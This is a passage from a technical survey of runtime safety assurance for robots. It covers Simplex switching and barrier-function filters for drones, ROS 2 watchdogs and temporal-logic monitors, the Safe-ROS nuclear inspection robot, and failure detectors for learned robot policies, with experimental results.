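If the obstacle is 3.5 m away at a check, the advanced controller can continue, and even in the worst case the drone will stop about 6 cm short of the obstacle. If the distance is 3.4 m, waiting for the next check could leave the drone about 4 cm too little room to stop. The threshold is 3.44 m, longer than the 2.5 m braking distance, because the checks happen only ten times a second. With 50 checks a second, the threshold falls to 2.68 m.

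The formula includes the physical limits on what the advanced controller can make the drone do, but not how that controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof, provided the new one cannot exceed those limits.

Switching too early is also a problem. When engineers designed the F-16 system, they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers decided from the results that the automatic recovery should start only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

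### Returning control

If the decision module returns control as soon as its test passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Suppose the drone switches to the backup at 3.43 m. After 0.1 s of braking, it is 2.96 m from the obstacle and moving at 4.5 m/s. The threshold at that speed is 2.87 m, so the advanced controller regains control and accelerates, and the backup takes over again 0.1 s later. The drone remains recoverable throughout, but this "chatter" can wear out actuators and disturb other equipment.

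The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the module could return control only if the drone could recover from half a second of full acceleration. At 4.5 m/s, accelerating and then recovering would take almost 7 m, so the drone keeps braking. The advanced controller resumes only after the drone has stopped 0.93 m from the obstacle, since the rule requires 0.90 m when the drone is at rest.

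If that controller still heads for the obstacle, the cycle will repeat more slowly. A backup that also moves the drone away from the obstacle gives it more room. Hobbs and colleagues also describe "latched" designs, in which the backup stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person having assessed the problem. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

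### SOTER's drone experiments

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) presents a programming framework that builds these rules into a robot's software. The programmer supplies an advanced controller, a backup and a safety condition, and the compiler generates the decision module.

The module looks two checking periods ahead, because the backup also runs at intervals and may not act immediately after a switch. In the example above, this would raise the threshold from 3.44 m to 4.44 m. The advanced controller can regain control only when the drone is in a smaller "safer" set, from which no command could take it out of the safe set within two periods. It therefore keeps control for at least one period. The backup must also be able to bring the drone into the safer set in finite time, or the advanced controller might never resume.

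The researchers built a surveillance drone with three protected functions. The first kept the drone close to its planned path. Its advanced controller, supplied with the PX4 autopilot, flew fast but sometimes overshot corners and hit obstacles. The second function landed the drone if worst-case power use over two periods would leave too little charge for landing. The third protected a route planner into which the researchers had deliberately inserted bugs.

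On a course of four waypoints, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the advanced controller alone, 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. With SOTER, the drone therefore took 40 per cent longer than with the advanced controller alone, which could crash.

A longer test simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 km. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time, and the backups took over 109 times to prevent a possible failure. The drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had signalled the switch to the backup, but the computer had not run the backup in time. The paper's wording suggests that these crashes are separate from the 109 successful takeovers. If so, the backup came too late in nearly a quarter of the emergencies.

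SOTER's safety theorem assumes that the backup runs on schedule. The software used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which don't guarantee this, so the crashes don't contradict the theorem. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they left testing this for later work. The setting was also simpler than a real city, with fixed obstacles at known positions and no wind.

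### Filtering commands instead of switching

A safety filter changes the advanced controller's command only as much as needed to keep the drone safe, whereas Simplex replaces it completely. Many filters use a control barrier function *h*, a formula for the remaining safety margin that is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the drone above, *h* = 2*bd* − *v*² works because it reaches zero when the distance to the obstacle equals the braking distance.

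The filter accepts a command *u*, here the acceleration, only if

*L*_f *h* + *L*_g *h* · *u* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which the drone's present motion alone would change the margin, and the second is the change that the command adds. Their sum is the rate of change of *h*. The third term sets how fast the margin may shrink. Because *α* increases with *h* and is zero at the edge of the safe set, the drone may reduce the margin quickly when it is large but cannot reduce it further at the edge.

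At 5 m/s, with *α*(*h*) = 5*h*, the inequality becomes

−50 − 10*u* + 5(10*d* − 25) ≥ 0.

The −50 is the margin the drone loses each second just by flying forward. Accelerating makes the second term negative, while braking makes it positive. If the advanced controller's command breaks the inequality, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that satisfies it. The table compares the two methods for a drone at 5 m/s whose advanced controller requests full acceleration.

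| Distance to obstacle | Simplex | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | Accelerate at 4 m/s² |
| 4.0 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | Accelerate at 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.5 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | Hold speed |
| 3.0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier than Simplex but more gently. Hobbs and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated both methods on a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, with ten updates a second. The filter was slightly more conservative because of the *α* term. A larger *α* would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt. The inequality has to hold continuously, so a filter that updates only ten times a second needs extra margin, as Simplex does.

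Researchers disagree about whether filters eliminate chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say they do, because the filtered command varies smoothly with the state. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the safety constraint on and off repeatedly. The first claim is about the mathematical case where the state is known exactly, so the second is likely to matter more on a robot with noisy sensors.

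A more serious problem is that the filter may find no acceptable command, for instance when two obstacles require opposite movements or the motors are too weak. The function *h* has to allow for the motors' limits, and such a function is hard to find for a complicated machine. *FastBridge* (2026), a filter for fast drone flight, addresses this with a backup that brings the drone to a hover. It proves that whenever the simulated manoeuvre avoids collisions and ends with room to spare, the backup's own command satisfies the filter's condition, so the filter has at least one acceptable command.

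Ordinary barrier functions also have trouble with a hovering quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Llanes, Abate and Coogan explain in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* that a level quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so no command immediately affects its sideways acceleration. The term containing *u* disappears from the inequality, which can then no longer guide the command. Their filter instead simulates the backup and checks whether the drone could still reach a safe region. In a test with two real quadrotors, the controller sent both to the same point and the filter kept them apart. The filter took under 5 milliseconds to calculate all the positions and speeds the pair might reach, and it updated its commands 100 times a second.

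*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead applies the condition to the fourth derivative of the margin, the first one that the motors' turning force affects directly. In three real flights among nine cylinders, the filter steered a quadrotor around obstacles on its straight planned path. The filter ran on the drone's own computer at 250 Hz.

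That planned path led into obstacles, so following it accurately would have caused a crash. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) makes the general point that a controller can track its path closely and still be unsafe.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup in flight

Traditional Simplex requires engineers to prove the backup controller safe in advance, which can be as hard as proving the advanced controller safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove that requirement by checking the backup's plan during operation, so neither controller needs a prior proof.

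At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The backup adds a series of commands to follow it, for example to slow down and stop. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the robot would stay safe throughout and could remain safe indefinitely afterwards. The robot then carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the next proposal fails the check or arrives too late, the robot follows the stored sequence.

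The safety proof shows that the robot always has a safe sequence available, because it starts with one and the module replaces it only with another safe sequence. A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe but useless, so a second theorem shows that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

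Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The module rejected the advanced controller's command ten times, and the robots never came closer to each other than 1.724 units. The required minimum was 1.7. In another test, neural networks steered groups of F-16s. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required minimum of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

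The architecture can also intervene less than a cautious backup would. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them get as close as 1,600 feet, so they stayed closer to their intended routes.

This approach requires more computation in flight. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft one after another, checking a 30-second manoeuvre would take about 8 seconds, longer than the two seconds between new commands. The stored sequence would keep the aircraft safe in the meantime, but the advanced controller would have to hand over control more often.

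### What the guarantees assume

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues proved general rules for Simplex, using software to check each logical step. The rules make a design's assumptions explicit by requiring the designer to show that the drone starts safe, that it stays safe under the advanced controller until a check detects trouble, and that the backup can keep it safe from there. If the design returns control to the advanced controller, the designer must also show that the advanced controller's switching test passes at that moment.

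One of their examples is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. The advanced controller can fly the drone within an inner circle, and the backup controller turns it around in the surrounding ring. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the turning radius. With illustrative values of 20 m/s, two checks a second and a 50 m turning radius, the minimum width is 110 m. In another example, one drone follows another. Trying to prove that system safe revealed a maximum time between checks, which the designers then had to add as a requirement.

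The proofs treat the advanced controller as a black box but still assume a limit on the drone's speed. Runtime assurance in general depends on four conditions, and the earlier drone example shows what happens when each one fails.

The state estimate must be accurate. Suppose the drone's software places an obstacle at 3.5 m when it is at 3.0 m. The decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge for another 0.1 s, and the drone can then hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s even with full braking. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.5 m, they can add that distance to the threshold. Such a margin would not have helped Schiaparelli, whose attitude error was far outside any reasonable allowance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception itself, so that a simpler and more dependable method supports the learned one. It favours using different algorithms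 or types of sensor for the two methods, to limit common-cause failures.

Many flight tests avoid this problem. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation* and *Policy Library CBF* (2026), whose quadrotor flew among moving obstacles, both used a motion-capture system in the room to measure the drone's position. Their results are good evidence for the filters but little evidence of how the drones would cope with a wrong position estimate outdoors.

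The model of the drone must also be correct. If a tailwind reduces the braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the worst-case threshold rises from 3.44 m to about 4.17 m. A drone that still uses the old value can hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s. Designers can plan for the worst disturbance within a stated range, but a wide range makes the robot more cautious all the time. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) estimates uncertain properties of the drone during flight and adjusts the safety margin to the remaining error. *Neural Barriers* (2026) trains a neural network on up to about a minute of recent flight data to predict the difference between the model and the real drone. This method must collect enough data before it can begin, so it suits persistent errors better than sudden ones.

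Losing a rotor can suddenly invalidate the backup controller's model of the drone, just when the drone needs that backup. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) designed a controller for a quadrotor with one failed rotor, proved that it keeps the drone on its path under certain conditions, and tested it in simulation. A Simplex design could use such a controller as a second backup, but it would first have to detect the rotor failure.

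The delay must stay within its limit, and in SOTER's 34 crashes it did not. In the example, if the backup starts 0.1 s later than the formula allows, the drone can hit the obstacle at more than 3 m/s. A longer look-ahead helps only if the delay has a known maximum, so the worst-case computing time matters more than the average. In Jäger and colleagues' tests, the worst case was almost 150 times the average.

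The monitor and the backup must also keep working. To avoid a common-cause failure, Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that its data are plausible. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This leaves the pilot without automatic protection. The section on the Unmanned Little Bird helicopter discusses the harder problem of an attacker who can alter the monitor.

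### Safe driving that spoils the mission

A robot can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this with a simulated car in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. The car's faulty planner sometimes made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use so much of its fuel budget that it could not finish. A monitor that checks only for collisions accepts all of these commands. SOTER's battery function already guarded against more than collisions, but only by making sure that the drone could land.

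Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead and rejects any that would make the car unsafe or unable to complete its mission. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Each method had 108 simulated runs with planner faults. The unprotected planner completed 44 per cent of its missions. A Simplex design that checked only driving safety also completed 44 per cent and detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised the success rate to 73 per cent. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, success rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

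Much of the difference came from predicting several steps ahead. The car completed 52 per cent of its missions with a one-step prediction and 72 per cent with a four-step prediction. Longer predictions barely raised the completion rate. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands when it predicted four steps ahead, 11 per cent at six steps and 2 per cent at eight. This irregular pattern may reflect a small number of runs.

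The fallback activated in all 30 of the new monitor's failed runs but could not save the mission, and 24 of those runs also failed on driving safety. Slowing down may prevent a collision, but it does not return a car to a checkpoint it missed. Tsai and Hariri therefore propose a stronger recovery controller that can also plan a new route.

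## A nuclear inspection robot that checks its own commands: Safe-ROS and runtime verification

A monitor like those in the drone designs has to read the robot's state and the commands of the controller it checks. This is fairly easy on many robots because they run on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework for connecting a robot's software. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software is divided into separate programs called nodes. One node might read the lidar, another plan the route and another drive the wheels. Nodes mostly communicate by publishing messages on named topics. A lidar node publishes its scans on a topic such as "/scan", and any node that needs them subscribes to it. Nodes can also use services, which pair one request with one reply, and actions, which handle long tasks such as driving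 to another room.

Publishers send messages to a topic rather than to specific subscribers, so a developer can add a monitor that subscribes to the topic without changing any other node. The monitor can read messages between subsystems but not what happens inside them, so a corrupted value inside the route planner stays hidden until it changes a message.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

The simplest monitors check only that a node is still running. The node sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed rate. Each heartbeat restarts a watchdog timer in the monitor, and if the timer runs out, the monitor acts.

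*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) used such timers on a driverless race car running ROS 2. The car stops if it receives no satellite positions for 500 milliseconds. At 40 m/s it covers 20 m in that time, the longest distance the team felt safe driving on an estimated position alone. The timeout for signals from race control is 25 seconds, in which the car covers a kilometre at that speed. A shorter timeout would have stopped the car wherever the track had poor radio coverage.

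The right response depends on which node has crashed. Normally the monitor signals a dedicated node to stop the car gently. If that node has crashed, the monitor sends a target speed of zero to the speed controller, and if the speed controller has crashed, it sends a brake command itself. If the link to the car's hardware has also failed, it can only shut off the engine. The monitor sends its own heartbeat to the gentle-stop node, which stops the car if the monitor fails.

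ROS 2 has similar checks built in. According to ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings*, a "deadline" sets the longest expected gap between messages on a topic, and "liveliness" sets how long a publisher may go without showing that it is alive. By default both durations are unspecified, which usually means infinite, so a developer who keeps the defaults has no watchdog. The automatic liveliness setting also counts all of a node's publishers as alive when any one of them sends a message, so a node that still publishes its battery level but has stopped publishing speed commands would still pass the liveliness check.

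Heartbeats don't detect a node that keeps running but sends wrong data or makes bad decisions. Harder and colleagues expected a node on the race car to crash no more than about once a season, while bad or late data occurred at least weekly. Unsafe decisions based on healthy data, such as losing track of an opponent while overtaking, could happen every time the car ran.

### From a written requirement to a monitor

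Runtime verification can catch wrong decisions by checking a running system against a precise specification of correct behavior. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, contrasts it with model checking, which is done before the system runs and explores every state that a model of the system can reach. A runtime monitor examines only the execution that actually happens, so it can handle software too complicated to model in full.

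*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA toolchain for building such monitors. An engineer writes the requirement in restricted English, with separate fields for the condition, component, timing and response. The FRET tool translates it into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Ogma and Copilot then turn the formula into C code with a predictable running time and wrap it in a ROS 2 node. The engineer also lists the topic that supplies each variable. In the paper's example, if a drone's motor draws too much current for 10 seconds in high wind, the current must return to its limit within another 10 seconds.

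A simpler rule shows how the monitor works. Suppose that after the lidar reports an obstacle within 0.5 m, a stop command must follow within 0.2 s. In metric temporal logic, which allows time limits, this is

**G** (near → **F**≤0.2 stop).

**G** means "at every moment" and **F**≤0.2 means "at some moment in the next 0.2 s". A monitor cannot observe the future, so it checks the equivalent condition that no past report of a near obstacle has gone unanswered for more than 0.2 s. It needs to store only the time of the oldest unanswered report. A stop command clears that time. If the stored time is ever more than 0.2 s old, the robot has broken the rule.

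In the following trace, a person steps in front of the robot twice.

| Time | Message | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Lidar: nearest obstacle 0.80 m | No stop due |
| 0.25 s | Lidar: 0.45 m | Stop due by 0.45 s |
| 0.30 s | Drive at 0.3 m/s | Undecided |
| 0.40 s | Stop | Answered in time |
| 0.50 s | Lidar: 0.90 m | No stop due |
| 0.75 s | Lidar: 0.40 m | Stop due by 0.95 s |
| 0.85 s | Drive at 0.3 m/s | Undecided |
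| 1.00 s | Lidar: 0.35 m | Violated |

The deadline passed at 0.95 s, but the monitor did not report the violation until the next message arrived at 1.00 s. The nodes that Perez and colleagues generate also recheck their rules only when new data arrive. If the lidar and the controller had both stopped sending messages after 0.85 s, such a monitor would never have reported the violation. It therefore needs its own timer or a separate heartbeat check.

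The wording of the rule matters too. If the person had stayed in front of the robot, the scan at 0.50 s would have set a new deadline, and a controller that had sent only one stop command would have broken the rule even though the robot was standing still. A better rule might apply only at the moment an obstacle comes within the limit. FRET has a simulator and diagrams to help engineers notice how such differences in wording change a rule's meaning.

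Without the time limit, the rule would be useless to a runtime monitor. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that a monitor can confirm "a good state is eventually reached" once it happens, and can refute "a bad state is never reached" once the bad state occurs. It can never confirm or refute "every near obstacle is eventually followed by a stop", because the robot might still stop after any delay, and might fail to stop next time even if it always has so far. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) proposes judging a similar rule, that every request is eventually granted, from how long earlier requests took, but a safety engineer would do better to set a deadline.

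Even a rule with a deadline depends on the monitor receiving every relevant message. If the controller sends its stop command but the message never reaches the monitor, the monitor will report a violation that did not occur. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proves that, for a class of rules spanning several nodes, no monitor with a deadline can always be correct, decisive and available if an attacker can suppress messages. A monitor that must never be wrong therefore has to be able to report "inconclusive", and the designer has to choose what the robot does when that happens. Stopping is the cautious choice, but it lets an attacker halt the robot by blocking messages, which is the attack *GeoShield* is meant to limit.

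Checking the formula takes very little time compared with a 0.2 s deadline. *RyBench* (Dündar and Ulus, 2026) measured the delay from sending a message to receiving a verdict, at 100,000 messages a second. For a rule of this type, one monitoring tool had a median delay of under a microsecond when the programs shared memory, and about 17 to 22 microseconds when messages passed through the computer's network software.

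### Safe-ROS in a nuclear store

Perez and colleagues generate nodes that report violations but do not prevent them. An ordinary subscriber cannot block a command, because the motors' software receives it directly from the sender. To block commands, a monitor has to sit between the sender and that software and pass on only acceptable messages. If the monitor then crashes, it cuts off good commands as well as bad ones.

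In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put such a node in the command path of an inspection robot, an AgileX Scout Mini. This four-wheeled vehicle has a lidar and is intended for routine inspection at a UK nuclear site. The prototype used ROS 1, the previous generation of the framework, which also has nodes and topics.

Safe-ROS has two parts. A standard navigation system works out the robot's position, plans a route and publishes speed commands. It uses probabilistic methods that can produce unsafe movements when the sensors are noisy or the position estimate is wrong. A separate safety system contains "safety instrumented functions", a term from the nuclear and chemical industries for functions that act when a specified hazard arises. The prototype has one such function, which must stop the robot immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

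A Java program reads the lidar scans and, if the shortest distance is below 5 cm, passes the fact "too close" to a small decision-making program called an agent. The agent's only rule is to send a stop signal and record "stopped" when it receives this fact. An interceptor node between the navigation system and the wheels normally forwards speed commands unchanged. After a stop signal, it replaces them with a zero-speed command, which serves as the robot's backup controller.

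The researchers verified two parts of this chain. They used a model checker to check every possible execution of the agent and showed that whenever it registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped". They modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it outputs only zero speed while a stop is in force and otherwise leaves commands unchanged.

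These proofs cover less than the written requirement. The requirement says "immediately", but the model checker could not express time limits, so an agent that took an hour to react would also have passed. The agent records "stopped" after sending its signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. The Dafny proof applies to a model of the interceptor rather than to the Python code on the robot, and the model produces an output only when a speed command arrives. If the navigation system froze just after sending a command to drive, the modelled interceptor would have no new command to replace with zero, and the wheels would need their own watchdog. Benjumea and colleagues state that their guarantees exclude perception errors, message delays and motor problems.

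A 5 cm limit leaves little time to react. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², like the warehouse robot, and the whole chain takes 0.2 s to react, it can stop within 5 cm only from speeds up to 0.2 m/s. The published code also compares the lidar reading directly with the 5 cm limit, so unless other software corrects for the sensor's position, the distance is measured from the sensor rather than the robot's bumper.

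The team first tested the robot on a tour of three inspection points in a simulated nuclear waste store. The safety system stopped it so often that the researchers had to adjust the route planner to keep it away from walls, and the system still intervened several times. They then tested the robot in a laboratory with cones and barrels, moving obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while it was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit. The paper does not give the number of trials or the stopping distances, so the tests show that the safety system works but not how reliably.

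Benjumea and colleagues tested one requirement, and they acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could have met it. They chose software because they want later versions to do things a cut-off cannot, such as guiding the robot back to a door. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, since the robot may come to rest beside a hazard.

The two parts of the prototype also share a computer and a lidar. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes a "guard" as a safety function that is diverse, independent and segregated from the robot's control system, sensors and actuators. Safe-ROS has some diversity, because the agent runs in Java and the navigation system in Python and C++. But if the lidar failed to detect a barrel, both parts would miss it, a common-cause failure that neither proof addresses. The researchers plan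 to use separate computers and redundant sensors in a final version.

### Stopping a task that has already started

Safe-ROS can stop the wheels by replacing one message with another. An action, such as one node requesting that another drive the robot to a room, is harder to block because it continues after the first message. ROS 2 handles actions through three services and two topics, which carry the request, progress reports, status, result and any cancellation. If a monitor simply discards a forbidden request, the node that sent it waits indefinitely for a reply, and discarding a progress report doesn't stop the robot.

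*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitoring tool to follow each action from request to result. If a new request breaks a rule, the monitor returns a proper refusal. If a violation appears after the robot has accepted the task, the monitor sends a cancellation.

They tested the tool on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper. Separate software packages control driving and arm movements, and neither has full information about the other. The monitor enforced three rules:

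- the robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position
- it must refuse new arm movements while driving
- it must refuse to open the gripper while driving.

In one test, the robot received a request to open the gripper while it was carrying a box. It dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it rejected the request and continued to its destination.

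This monitor is far slower than the ones in *RyBench*. It converts each message to text, sends it to a separate checking program and waits for a reply. With one pair of communicating programs, it added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across all test conditions, the median run took 6.5 times as long as without monitoring, and a run of 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The test actions were very short calculations, so the ratio would be smaller for a drive lasting half a minute. The checking program approved everything without evaluating any rules, so real rules would add some time. These delays hardly matter when a robot is deciding whether to start a drive but could matter in a fast control loop.

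### Faults that no rule describes

All these monitors catch only what someone thought to specify. For example, the three rules for the robot with the arm allow the arm to unfold while the robot is driving. Suppose the robot accepts an arm movement while parked and, a moment later, a request to drive. The arm has barely moved and still counts as folded, so the rules allow the drive, and the arm then unfolds during the drive. Paltrinieri and Ferrando mention another gap, where the robot has completed a grasp but is still holding a fixed handle when it starts to drive.

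Rules about outcomes avoid part of this problem. The 5 cm rule, like the decision module in Simplex, works regardless of why the robot got too close. But someone still has to foresee the hazard. A robot approaching an open stairwell may have no obstacle within 5 cm, so the rule would let it continue.

Another approach is to specify which nodes should be running and report any differences. The monitor in *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* compares the running nodes with a model of the robot, and flags missing nodes as errors and unexpected ones as warnings. It can therefore report an unauthorised program that nobody anticipated. Keeping intruders out is a separate task, which the section on the Unitree G1 covers. The monitor doesn't read the messages on the robot's topics, so it can't detect harmful commands from an approved node.

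A monitor can also look for trends. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that repeated replanning or frequent safety interventions can reveal shrinking margins before any single event counts as a failure. In the Safe-ROS simulation, for example, the frequent stops showed that the planner's routes ran too close to walls, although no rule covered routes.

Nobody can write a complete list of rules for camera images, because nobody can specify every arrangement of pixels that represents a pedestrian. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes learned monitors that classify predicted situations as acceptable or not, but lists the more general and precise notions of correctness found in written specifications as a goal for future research.

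*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a design for automated cars. A function monitor checks whether several perception models agree about the objects in a safety zone around the car. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed, steering and braking distance. An anomaly monitor, which is a neural network, checks whether the scene resembles the data used to train the perception models. If the car cannot resolve a problem itself, a remote control centre alerts a human operator, who can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop or steer the car. The car regains control only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

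The researchers tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model identified a truck and the lidar model found no vehicle, and this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote, which wasn't possible in the test because the car had only two models.

To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data had not included that posture, so the monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model with the recording and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person, and the monitor neither flagged the scene nor triggered an emergency stop. This is how the design should work, but the car's ordinary driving software would then have to avoid the person. The tests were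 qualitative and examined each monitor separately. The researchers have not yet tested the switch to a simpler, rule-based perception system, which is supposed to keep the car safe when the anomaly monitor flags an unfamiliar scene.

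## Robots run by neural networks: detecting that a learned policy is failing

The anomaly monitor on the Volkswagen checked a neural network that interprets a scene. A learned policy is a network that also chooses the robot's movements. Engineers usually train it by imitation. People demonstrate a task many times, and the network learns to produce similar movements from similar camera images. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies built on models trained on images and text, so they can attempt many tasks from a written instruction such as "pick up the knife and put it on the plate".

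Vision-language-action models (VLAs) often fail, especially at unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, put their success rates at the time as high as 80 to 90 per cent on tasks from training and at 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

### No correct output to compare with

The monitors in the earlier sections compare the robot's behaviour with something an engineer can write down, such as a possible altitude, a braking distance or a deadline. Nobody can write down the correct output of a learned policy. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that very different movements can all be right for the same camera image. For example, a robot may pick up any of three objects first, or pass an obstacle on either side. A wrong movement may also differ from a right one by only a centimetre.

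The usual health checks don't detect this kind of failure either. When a gripper misses a cup and the arm carries on to the shelf without it, the cameras still deliver sharp images, the policy's node sends its heartbeat, the commands arrive on time and every joint stays within its speed limit. In simulations for *SAFE*, two policies missed the object and still went on to the placing step.

Engineers can't list in advance all the ways a learned policy might fail, so monitors rely on indirect warning signs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy that failed in several ways when trying to put a square nut on a peg. Sometimes it never picked up the nut, sometimes it dropped the nut too early or too late, and sometimes it left the nut tilted on the peg.

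### Where the warning signs come from

A learned policy is more likely to fail when the scene differs from its training, so an unfamiliar input is one sign of possible failure. Random network distillation uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar an input is. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar scenes, so the size of the difference serves as a warning score. Xu and colleagues developed another score, logpZO, using a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise of a known size. The network's output tends to be unusually large when the observation is unfamiliar.

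A robot may cope well with something unfamiliar, such as a new tablecloth, so Römer and colleagues also measure how uncertain the policy is about its next movements. Many policies generate movements partly at random, so a monitor can request several plans for the same image and compare them. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy has two clear options, but if they scatter in between, it probably has none. The variance is high in both cases, so the researchers use entropy, which stays low when the plans form a few tight groups. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both novelty and uncertainty stay high over a short period.

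Plans that change too much from one moment to the next can also be a sign of failure. A policy typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced STAC, a measure that compares the overlapping parts. A robot that repeats the same useless movement would pass this test, so the paper pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing.

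Generating many plans makes STAC slower than logpZO. In Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC took 1.45 seconds with 256 plans per step, while logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds.

A failure detector can save computation by using the policy's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its neural network, because the policy already computes them. *SAFE* feeds the activations from the last layer into a small second network, which produces a failure score in under a millisecond. This second network learns from successful and failed runs, which need to be labeled only with how they ended.

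In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use only successful runs. They fit a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates from the activations how much of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with how much should remain at that point, and raises an alarm if the robot is behind schedule by more than a set threshold. For example, if a task normally takes 20 seconds, 25 per cent of it should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe's estimate is 60 per cent, the robot is 35 percentage points behind.

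The last option is a separate model that estimates the robot's progress from camera images. Robometer, for example, has four billion parameters and was trained on robot videos. Such a model is slower, but it works with any controller because it needs no access to the policy.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared these approaches on 600 simulated runs of a VLA called π0.5 across six tasks. Half of the runs were failures. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, the researchers trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three.

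| Warning sign | Monitor | Time per check | All six tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | FIPER's novelty score | 0.25 ms | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Unfamiliar activations | logpZO | 0.17 ms | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Scattered plans | FIPER's entropy score | 1.1 ms | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Changing plans | STAC | 0.40 ms | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Activations, trained with failures | *SAFE* | 0.12 ms | 0.93 | 0.90 |
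| Activations, progress estimate | Progress probe | 0.026 ms | 0.91 | 0.90 |
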